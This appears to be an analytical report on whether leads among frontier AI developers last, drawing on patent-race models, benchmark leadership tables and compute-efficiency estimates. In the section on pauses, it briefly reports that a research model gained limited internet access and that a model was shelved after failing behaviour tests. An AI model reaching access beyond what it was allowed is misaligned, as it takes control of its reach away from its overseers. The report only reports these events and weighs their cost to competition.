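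The follower falls further behind in every row, though copying from the leader could make up for some or all of the loss. The lower rows are probably more realistic for research in which each experiment depends on the last. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that a bigger cluster lets a developer run more experiments in each round, but learning from the results and trying again still takes time. The extra agents are also less useful if they have to wait for chips to test their ideas. The upper rows fit work that divides easily, such as fixing thousands of separate bugs or building training environments.

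A developer can also spend compute on longer thinking instead of more agents. Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Opus 5.0 think more between experiments, which raised its efficiency by an estimated 38 percent and its total cost by 53 percent. The interval for the efficiency estimate runs from a 14 percent loss to more than a doubling, so the benefit isn't certain. If real, it equals about 1.4 months of progress on TasteVal's recent trend. A follower could use this to offset part of a late release, but it would need spare compute, which followers tend to lack.

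The leading American developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, train their own frontier models, so none of them has to wait for another's release. Their estimated stocks of compute at the end of 2025 also differed by a factor of only about 1.5. With $\lambda = 0.6$, the developer with the most compute would have about 1.3 times the research output of the one with the least, compared with 4 times in the tenfold case. Unequal access to AI researchers should therefore widen the gap between these three and smaller developers more than the gaps among the three.

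## Whether an early lead lasts

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have comparable resources, so which of them is ahead in a few years may depend on how long a company can hold a lead. A first-mover advantage, the benefit of entering a market early, produces a winner-take-most outcome if it is strong enough.

A company can lead in research without leading in the market. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (April 2026) attributes OpenAI's strong position until autumn 2025 to its early start with ChatGPT. By spring, Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue from businesses after its coding tool went viral, even though OpenAI had the top model on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from December to early June.

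An encyclopedia entry, Lieberman's *First mover advantage*, lists four conditions and argues that an early lead won't last without at least one of them:

- The company can keep its technology to itself.
- It can secure scarce resources before others do.
- Customers find it costly to switch.
- The product becomes more useful as more people use it.

Lieberman writes that technology is hard to protect where progress is rapid, because rivals get more chances to overtake the leader. He also finds that securing resources early seldom helps much in practice, though AI chips may be an exception while they are scarce. Network effects are weak for chatbots, since a user doesn't get better answers just because a neighbour uses the same model. That leaves switching costs as the main protection for a lead in the market.

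### When a small lead makes rivals give up

Economists have studied research races mostly through patents, where the first to make a discovery takes the prize. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, asked when a tiny head start is enough to make a rival quit. In their basic model, two firms pursue a patent worth $V$. Each pays $c$ per unit of time, and its chance $\mu$ of making the discovery at any moment rises with its experience. Its expected profit at that moment is

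$$\mu V - c,$$

which is negative at first and positive later. One firm alone would make money on average, but two firms that raced to the end would both lose money.

If one firm starts a day before the other and both gain experience at the same speed, the early firm stays a day ahead. It will be the first to reach the point where continuing is worthwhile even against a rival. The late firm still expects a loss at that point, so it has to quit. Both firms can foresee this, so the late firm never starts, even though its chance of making the discovery first would have been almost as good as the leader's.

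The argument that an early lead lasts fails if the follower can leapfrog, meaning that it can overtake the leader in useful knowledge and not just get lucky at the end. This can happen when research has several stages, because a lucky breakthrough in an early stage can put the follower in front. It can also happen when firms see each other's progress only after a delay.

As an example of the delay, suppose two firms are racing for a patent worth \$100 million, and neither sees the other's choice until afterwards. The leader is one step from the finish and the follower is two. Each can advance one step for \$10 million, sprint two steps for \$30 million, or quit. If both finish together, the firm that has gone further wins, and a coin toss settles a tie. The leader wants to save money by going slowly only if the follower has quit, and the follower wants to sprint only if the leader is going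 slowly. In equilibrium, the leader sprints 40 percent of the time and otherwise goes slowly, while the follower sprints 40 percent of the time and otherwise quits. The follower therefore forces a tie 24 percent of the time and wins the patent 12 percent of the time.

In this model, a follower that is two or more steps behind quits at once. Shorter delays make followers quit over smaller gaps. A bigger prize makes evenly matched firms compete for longer. If the patent were worth \$200 million, two level firms could afford to start sprinting six steps from the patent instead of two.

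### When the leader pulls further ahead

A gap can also grow while both firms keep racing. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1985) models a two-stage race in which each firm chooses how much to spend on R&D. The leader always spends more than the follower, and both spend more if the follower catches up. In the paper's simulations, the follower was most likely to quit when fixed costs were high or the prize was small.

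In *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993) found that the gap between two competing firms tends to move towards the size that gives them the highest combined payoff, defined as profits minus the cost of effort. The table gives made-up profits for two markets.

| Leader's advantage | Leader and laggard, market A | Leader and laggard, market B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 and 4 | 5 and 5 |
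| One step | 8 and 2 | 6 and 2 |
| Two steps | 14 and 1 | 6.5 and 1.5 |

In market A, combined profits rise with the gap. Once the leader is one step ahead, another step is worth 6 to it, while catching up is worth 2 to the laggard, so the leader has more reason to work. In market B, another step is worth 0.5 to the leader and catching up is worth 3 to the laggard, so the gap tends to close. The cost of effort can change these results. Budd and colleagues found cases where the laggard works harder even though everything else favours the leader.

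*Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) argues that a laggard's choice of research can also widen the gap. Suppose the best method succeeds in 50 percent of attempts and another in 45 percent. If both firms use the best method, they succeed or fail together and the gap never changes. If the laggard uses the other method while the leader keeps the best one, the laggard gains a step 22.5 percent of the time and loses one 27.5 percent of the time. It accepts worse odds because copying the leader gives it no chance of catching up, and on average it falls further behind. Cabral suspects that races with more than two competitors are much more complicated, and AI has at least three at the frontier.

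### How well AI fits these models

Fudenberg and colleagues' result depends on two racing firms both losing money. This assumption doesn't fit the leading AI developers, which sell one model after another and share a fast-growing market. Anthropic's sales can roughly cover its research spending, even though it is competing with OpenAI. The assumption fits smaller developers better, but many of them have investors or a parent company willing to cover their losses.

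A follower can also overtake the leader. AI progress has come in stages, such as the move to reasoning models, and followers can copy much of what leaders discover. Developers keep finished models private for months, so rivals see one another's progress late. Under these conditions, the theory predicts that developers at similar levels of progress will keep competing.

Price competition gives the leader more reason to pull away. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic priced Claude Fable 5.2 at \$8 per million input tokens and \$40 per million output tokens, a fifth less than its predecessor. Eight days later OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra at the same prices, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon cost half as much or less. If evenly matched developers keep undercutting one another, a clear leader could earn more than all of them together, as in market A. This effect would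 be weaker if customers had different needs, because each developer could then keep its own part of the market.

### Who has led since 2023

The table lists each time one company's public model overtook another's for the highest score on the ECI, using Epoch AI's scores as of 1 September 2026.

| Date | New leader | Model | Margin over previous best (points) | Days until another company led |
|---|---|---|---|---|
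| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-4 | – | 352 |
| 29 February 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 0.3 | 40 |
| 9 April 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo | 1.1 | 72 |
| 20 June 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.2 | 84 |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI | o1-mini | 6.6 | 200 |
| 31 March 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.0 | 16 |
| 16 April 2025 | OpenAI | o3 | 2.4 | 216 |
| 18 November 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 2.8 | 23 |
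| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 2.0 | 180 |
| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 0.8 | At least 84 |

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes of the top model since Claude 3 Opus, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. Companies hold the lead for longer than individual models do, because in about half of those changes a company replaced its own model. OpenAI led for about 80 percent of the period in the table, and until June 2026 it never spent more than twelve weeks at a time out of first place.

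A new training method caused the largest change. OpenAI's first reasoning models put the company 6.6 points ahead in September 2024, and the full version of o1 extended the lead to 7.5 points in December. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet came within a point of o1 ten weeks later. Google took the lead in March 2025, so the breakthrough kept OpenAI in front for only six and a half months.

The other changes could have happened without a breakthrough. If several developers improve at the same pace but release models at different times, the one with the newest model will often lead. The margins in these changes are all about ten weeks of progress or less, and in each case the plausible ranges of the two models' scores overlap. The June 2026 change is itself uncertain, because an earlier version of Epoch AI's data puts GPT-5.5 Pro slightly above Claude Fable 5.

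The lead kept changing hands in the autumn. Claude Fable 5.2 passed Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis index in November, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Google's model still led by 53.9 percent to 51.4 percent on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Later that month GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, a new benchmark covering eleven fields from chip design to law, although *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) found the model poor at software engineering.

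### Whether self-improvement would change the pattern

For most of this period, people did most of the research, and a ten-week lead amounted to two or three points. If AI greatly sped up progress, a lead of the same length would mean a much larger gap in capability.

The race might come to resemble Fudenberg and colleagues' basic model, in which the firm with more experience always stays ahead. If a developer's models did its research, the speed of that research would depend on the models it already had. A follower would then find it harder to leapfrog the leader, especially if the leader kept its best model to itself. But secrecy also gives a follower less reason to give up, because it can't see how far behind it is.

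FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026*, a forecast apparently from early in the year, treats research automation as decisive. It ranks five developers on models, data, compute, talent and automation. Google had the best average rank, but FutureSearch predicted that Anthropic would lead at the end of 2026. It ranked Anthropic last in data and compute but gave more weight to talent and automation. Anthropic did top the Artificial Analysis index in late November, but this only weakly supports FutureSearch's reasoning, because release timing could explain a narrow lead just as well.

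### Why customers stay and why they leave

Customers who have connected a model to their own software, trained staff to use it or signed a contract lose something if they switch to another developer. Personal agents could make switching harder. An assistant that has handled someone's email and calendar for a year may have stored many of that person's preferences, and a rival assistant would have to learn them from scratch unless the user could transfer the records.

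Businesses are trying to stay free to switch AI models. Several executives told Axios that their IT teams avoid long commitments to any one model. Technology executives at several Wall Street banks want to offer their employees more than one model. Amazon, an early investor in Anthropic, has expanded access to OpenAI's models on its cloud service. A company that gets several models through one supplier can switch between them cheaply.

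Staying with one developer can also take work. TecAdmin warns that Claude Fable 5.2 rejects a setting that programs written for older Claude models may use, so some customers have to change their code to upgrade. For these customers, moving to a rival adds less work than it otherwise would.

Frequent changes in the lead can also discourage switching. If a rival's model would save a company $10,000 a month and switching would cost $50,000, the company saves money only if the advantage lasts more than five months. In the table, only OpenAI's leads lasted that long.

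Switching costs protect existing sales, which matter less when a market is growing quickly. If spending quadruples in a year and every existing customer spends the same amount as before, those customers supply only a quarter of the new total. Anthropic could therefore overtake OpenAI mainly by winning new business, without persuading many of OpenAI's customers to leave. Once growth slows, a company with loyal customers will be harder to displace.

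### Pauses, shelved models, regulation and theft

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. Rivals could keep working during the pause, but eleven days of progress at the recent pace adds only 0.4 points on the ECI. If progress were eight times as fast, the same pause would set a leader back by about three months of progress at today's pace, giving it a stronger reason not to stop.

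OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short in tests of whether it behaved as intended, Reuters reported. OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. A developer that shelves a model loses sales and a place in the rankings but keeps what it learned from the training. Followers also lose a little, because they can't rent the model or train on its answers.

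The effect of regulation depends on whom it covers. Suppose a government requires a two-month review before a developer can go beyond a certain level of capability, and the follower is six months behind. The gap shrinks while the leader waits, then returns to six months when the follower reaches the same level and has to wait too. If the follower is in a country without the rule, its lag falls to four months and stays there. Export controls on chips have the opposite effect, because they slow followers in China but not American leaders.

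Stealing the weights of the leader's model gives the thief that model at once, without the cost of training it, but doesn't slow the leader. The weights don't include the training data or the methods, so the thief may fall behind again when the leader finishes its next model. Theft would matter more if the stolen model could do AI research, because it could then help build its successor. Even then, the thief would need enough chips to run many copies.

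## What evidence would tell the forces apart

The best open models stayed about four to six months behind the leaders in early 2026. The forces that push developers apart may have been weak, or strong but offset by equally strong forces.

Suppose rising costs double a leader's compute advantage in a year, while distillation doubles the follower's efficiency relative to the leader's. The gap in effective compute stays the same, so measuring only the gap would miss both changes. If the leader then stopped the distillation and the follower lost what it had gained, the gap would double.

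A widening gap also has more than one possible explanation. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* suggests that the American lead may be growing because American companies use AI to speed up their research. It cites the large gains of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 over earlier models, but bigger training runs or better data could have produced the same gains.

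### Splitting the gap into compute and efficiency

The time lag gives an estimate of the whole gap in effective compute, and dividing out the compute gap leaves the gap in efficiency. If training compute grows by a factor of $g_C$ a year and efficiency by $g_E$, a lag of $L$ years corresponds to a gap of $(g_C\,g_E)^L$. The follower's efficiency relative to the leader's is then

$$\frac{E_F}{E_L} = \frac{C_L/C_F}{(g_C\,g_E)^L}.$$

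Epoch AI finds that training compute grows 5 times a year. If efficiency grows 3 times a year, effective compute grows 15 times, and a four-month lag corresponds to a gap of

$$15^{1/3} \approx 2.5.$$

A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute must therefore be about four times as efficient as the leader.

That answer depends heavily on the assumptions. Epoch AI's best guess for efficiency growth is 10 times a year, not 3. The lag is also uncertain. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The table shows how efficient the follower would have to be, relative to the leader, if the compute gap were always tenfold.

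| Time lag | Efficiency grows 2× a year | 3× a year | 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4.6 | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| 7 months | 2.6 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| 14 months | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

When efficiency grows faster, the same lag corresponds to a larger gap, so less is left for the follower's efficiency to explain. With a seven-month lag and tenfold growth, the difference in compute accounts for the entire gap.

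The growth rates are also partly circular, because the calculation uses them to find the differences between developers, but estimating them well requires knowing those differences already. Many estimates are based on the assumption that all developers are equally efficient at any given time. But GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. Treating that difference as a month of general progress would give a growth rate of $5^{12}$, or more than 200 million times a year. Epoch AI reports an argument by Whitfill that the same assumption could make one of its own estimates up to nine times too high.

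### From spending to training compute

The tenfold figure comes from companies' total spending on compute, including the cost of serving users. Epoch AI also estimates training compute for a few models.

| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (operations) | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | $5.0 \times 10^{26}$ | 147.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | July 2025 | $4.8 \times 10^{24}$ | 145.8 |
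| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | $4.9 \times 10^{24}$ | 140.8 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | $6.6 \times 10^{25}$ | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ | 148.2 |

GPT-5 took about 11 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5 and scored 1.8 points higher. At 15 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute, that lead should take only 1.3 times as much compute, so Kimi K2.5 was nearly nine times as efficient. But it came out almost six months later. Moonshot was about five times as efficient as OpenAI by January if the efficiency of OpenAI's methods tripled each year, or about three times if it grew tenfold each year. A factor of around four is plausible for training compute as well, although Epoch AI calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative.

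Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b allow a comparison at equal compute. Qwen3-235B scored five points higher, which corresponds to about twice the efficiency. However, the plausible ranges of the two scores overlap, and OpenAI may not have used its best methods in a model it gave away.

### What could make a follower more efficient than the leader

Copying methods can at most make a follower as efficient as the leader. Distillation can make it look more efficient, because the estimate of the follower's training compute leaves out the compute the leader used to train the teacher model. Epoch AI's guess of a several-fold saving would explain most or all of a fourfold advantage. The follower may also have good ideas of its own. Or it may have tuned its model to the benchmarks, in which case part of the advantage isn't real.

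Skipping experiments could also help followers if the tenfold gap is in research compute, but Epoch AI's figures for MiniMax and Zhipu give little sign that followers can skip many.

The closest existing decomposition suggests that leaders may be the more efficient ones. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between late 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and fitted

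$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = \beta_0 + \beta\log_{10} c + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon,$$

where $y$ is a model's score, $c$ is its training compute, $\delta_t$ is the progress that all developers share by period $t$, $\nu_j$ is the advantage of developer $j$, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever is peculiar to the model. A difference in $\nu$ converts into a compute saving when divided by $\beta$. For OpenAI and DeepSeek the estimates give

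$$10^{(0.805-0.282)/0.789} \approx 4.6,$$

so OpenAI would have been more than four times as efficient as DeepSeek.

This result is uncertain because the standard error of OpenAI's advantage is almost as large as the advantage itself. The analysis also leaves out reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1. Followers may have become relatively more efficient since then by training on the leaders' reasoning. Nobody has repeated the analysis with newer models, so it's still unclear whether followers are more or less efficient than leaders.

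### What each force predicts

Rising costs, private data and self-improvement can all widen the same overall gap, but each should also leave traces that the others don't.

| Main force | What should happen | Evidence so far | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising costs | Gaps follow compute, and fewer developers stay near the frontier | Compute explains most frontier progress up to early 2025, but new developers keep appearing | Developers with very different compute stay level for years |
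| Private data | Gaps are widest on new tests and on tasks whose training data are hard to copy | Mixed | Lags are the same on equally hard tasks with public and private data |
| Self-improvement | The leader's efficiency grows faster than followers' at equal compute, first in unreleased models | Anthropic has sped up, but no follower has published comparable figures | Efficiency grows equally fast at leaders and followers |
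| Convergence | Lags shorten even as compute gaps grow | Lags are shorter in hacking and roughly steady on the ECI | Lags lengthen while compute gaps stay the same |

### Whether gaps follow compute

Mertens and colleagues provide the best evidence that reaching the frontier takes compute. Training compute grew about 5,000-fold from Llama 2, the best model in their first period, to GPT-4.5, the best in their last. Shared improvements in methods were equivalent to only a 7.5-fold increase in compute. They attribute 77 percent of Llama 2's performance and 88 percent of GPT-4.5's to compute.

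That comparison is between the best models of different years, though, while divergence concerns different developers at the same time. Among 122 models from the major developers, compute explains a smaller share of the differences in scores, about 45 percent. The figure for GPT-4.5's compute is also doubtful, because it is eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which came out later. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the least certain estimates, and compute was still the largest factor.

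Judging from a few models can be misleading. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used over seven times as much compute for Grok 4 as OpenAI did for GPT-5, yet Grok 4 scored lower. Models from a single developer also vary widely. After allowing for compute and release date, Mertens and colleagues found that a developer's 90th-percentile model was 41 times as efficient as its 10th-percentile model.

So far, the number of new entrants hasn't fallen. The investor Tunguz lists three very large models that developers released or previewed within five days in July 2026: Thinking Machines' Inkling, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. But Inkling, the only one from a newcomer, was well behind the leaders, and a count of new models would include many others like it. A better measure would be the number of developers within six months of the leader each year. If that number fell as gaps in compute grew,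 the argument that training costs widen the gaps between developers would be much stronger.

Export controls complicate the test because they can widen a compute gap without any change in costs. If only Chinese followers fell further behind, export controls would be a likelier cause than cost. If Mistral and other followers that can buy chips freely also fell further behind, cost would be the better explanation.

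Smuggling makes the compute gap between the United States and China hard to measure. Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips implies that China had a total of between about 1.6 and 2.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which alone makes the gap uncertain by a factor of 1.8.

### Whether gaps are widest where data are hard to copy

Scores on new or private tests don't isolate the effect of private data, because those tests are often harder as well. In CAISI's results, GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek V4 Pro by 33 points on ARC-AGI-2, which is partly private, and by only 3 on SMT 2025, a public mathematics contest. But in both cases its odds of solving a task were about four times V4 Pro's. The mathematics figure is rough, because both models scored near 100 percent, where one or two answers can change the odds a great deal. On FrontierScience, a set of hard science problems that neither model had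 mastered, the odds differed by a factor of only 1.3. The gap therefore depends on the subject, but it isn't clearly larger on private tests.

*GIM* (2026) ranked 47 model configurations separately on its public and private questions, which combine several kinds of thinking. The two rankings were nearly identical, with a correlation of about 0.97. This is good evidence that the models hadn't memorised the public answers. It doesn't rule out tuning, which would also raise scores on private questions of the same kind, so testers need new kinds of tasks to detect it.

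In one such test, models reason about photos of half-built IKEA furniture. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the best score rose from 28 to 80 percent in ten months and that open models trailed by about seven months. That lag is longer than the four months on the ECI, but only slightly longer than the six months under the stricter rule. The test also uses just 60 photos of three pieces of furniture.

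UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a longer lag on long tasks than on short ones. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on 70 separate hacking problems and almost seven months behind in a simulated attack with 32 steps. Private training environments for long tasks could explain the difference. But the institute can't tell whether GLM-5.2 got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. More compute or better research could also have helped the leaders with either.

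A cleaner test would hold difficulty constant by using tasks that take a skilled person equally long, half in widely used open-source software and half in specialised commercial programs with little public material. If private data were widening the gap, open models should be much further behind on the commercial programs. Kimi K3's near tie with Claude Fable 5 on a private test of office work counts against this explanation, unless Moonshot bought or copied similar data. Outsiders could check that if developers disclosed what share of their training data came from their own models, vendors, users and rivals' models.

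### Whether the leader's efficiency is pulling away

The most direct sign of self-improvement would be a leader whose training efficiency, meaning what it gets from the same compute, grows faster each year than followers can match. Public data already allow a rough estimate of this growth for some followers. DeepSeek used about $4.0 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train its May 2025 version of R1 and $4.2 \times 10^{24}$ to train DeepSeek-V3.2 in December. Epoch AI's scores for the two models are 142.2 and 146.5. A gain of 4.3 points in six months at nearly constant compute corresponds to efficiency growth of about 3 times a year. This estimate is very uncertain because the plausible ranges of the scores overlap.

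No one outside the leading companies can do the same calculation for those companies' models. Epoch AI has no figures for the training compute of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed is the nearest substitute, but it covers only one company and doesn't compare models at equal compute.

*Measuring AI R&amp;D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research and what effects this has had. The most useful one here is the yearly reduction in the compute needed to reach a fixed score. Chan and colleagues consider this moderately to highly feasible, though a developer might have to train extra models it would never sell.

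The measure doesn't show why efficiency improved. Better data would raise it, and so would larger training runs, because some methods save a larger proportion of compute at scale. In a fair comparison, the leader and the follower would therefore each train a model every year with the same fixed budget. Even then, distillation could hide the leader's progress, because a follower that trains on the leader's newest outputs gains some of the leader's improvement, and its efficiency may seem to grow just as fast. The difference should appear first between the leader's unreleased models, which nobody else can copy, and the followers' best models.

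Measures of how research gets done can show whether AI is a likely cause of a widening gap. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking how researchers spend their time, how much compute goes to running models inside the company, and how research spending is split between compute and staff. Changes in these measures could have other explanations. The share spent on compute could rise because training runs got bigger. The number of researchers might even go up before full automation, because people become more valuable while AI can do most of the job but not all of it.

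Self-improvement would look less important if these indicators rose sharply at a leader while its efficiency at fixed compute kept growing at the old rate. It would also look less important as a cause of divergence if followers' efficiency growth sped up as much as the leader's.

### Whether lags shorten as compute gaps grow

Even a steady lag can be evidence of convergence. Open models have stayed the same distance behind the frontier in capability while falling further behind in training compute. Unless the overall pace of progress has changed, their relative efficiency must have risen enough to offset the growing compute gap. But some of the extra compute at the frontier may have achieved little. Epoch AI notes that the best models don't always have the most training compute, and suspects that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were inefficient for their size.

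The shorter lag in hacking is stronger evidence. UK AISI matched recent open models with closed ones released up to February 2026. But Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then brought some of the largest jumps AISI had ever measured, and it says it can't predict from its earlier comparison whether open models will repeat them.

How often leaders release models also affects the measured lag. According to Cloutier and colleagues, leading models came out every 213 days on average in the early years and every 51 days in the era of agents. Halfway between releases, the newest leading public model is now about 26 days old instead of 107. This alone would have lengthened followers' measured lags by about 80 days, because the public could see the leaders' progress sooner, so followers may have caught up more than their lags suggest.

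A follower may also fall behind in capability because it concentrates on cheap models, even if it could keep up. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost 28 cents per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost \$12.50. But leaders sell cheap models too. In CAISI's tests, V4 Pro was about as capable as OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini, and its cost ranged from 53 percent less to 41 percent more, depending on the test. A preference for low prices therefore doesn't explain why DeepSeek had no stronger, more expensive model to offer.

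The case for convergence would weaken if lags between developers grew while compute gaps stayed the same, or if the lags shrank only on public benchmarks. The new defences against distillation should provide further evidence in 2027.

### What developers could disclose

Developers could remove much of the guesswork by disclosing how much compute each model's training took and when that training ended. Outsiders could use the compute figure to calculate efficiency, and the date to tell whether a model came late because research was slow or because its release was delayed. Even a little disclosure can help a lot. Epoch AI, for example, has used published power figures to estimate chip stocks.

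Developers have reasons to withhold these figures. Chan and colleagues expect leading companies to be willing to publish efficiency gains as advertising, while companies that are behind may not want to reveal that they are. They suggest that governments could collect sensitive figures in confidence and publish industry totals. Totals would help show whether AI research is speeding up, but not whether the gap between companies is growing. If the leader's efficiency grew sixfold and a follower's twofold, the average would be the same as if both had grown fourfold. A government or an auditor would have to compare the companies individually, even if it published only whether the gap had grown.

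They would also have to measure the same things. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that Anthropic has reported on its contributors' productivity and on AI's role in its development work, but that it is unclear what level of these measures should count as too risky. Divergence between developers is easier to judge in this respect because it requires no threshold, but it does require the same figures from at least one follower.

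Proposals mentioned in the paper would limit the compute that developers may use for capabilities research and make them wait before using a new model for AI research. The wait would help test whether self-improvement explains a leader's pace. If the leader's efficiency growth slowed soon after the rule took effect, while its compute kept growing at the same rate, self-improvement would be the most likely reason for its earlier pace. If efficiency growth didn't slow, the newest models had probably contributed less than their developers believed.
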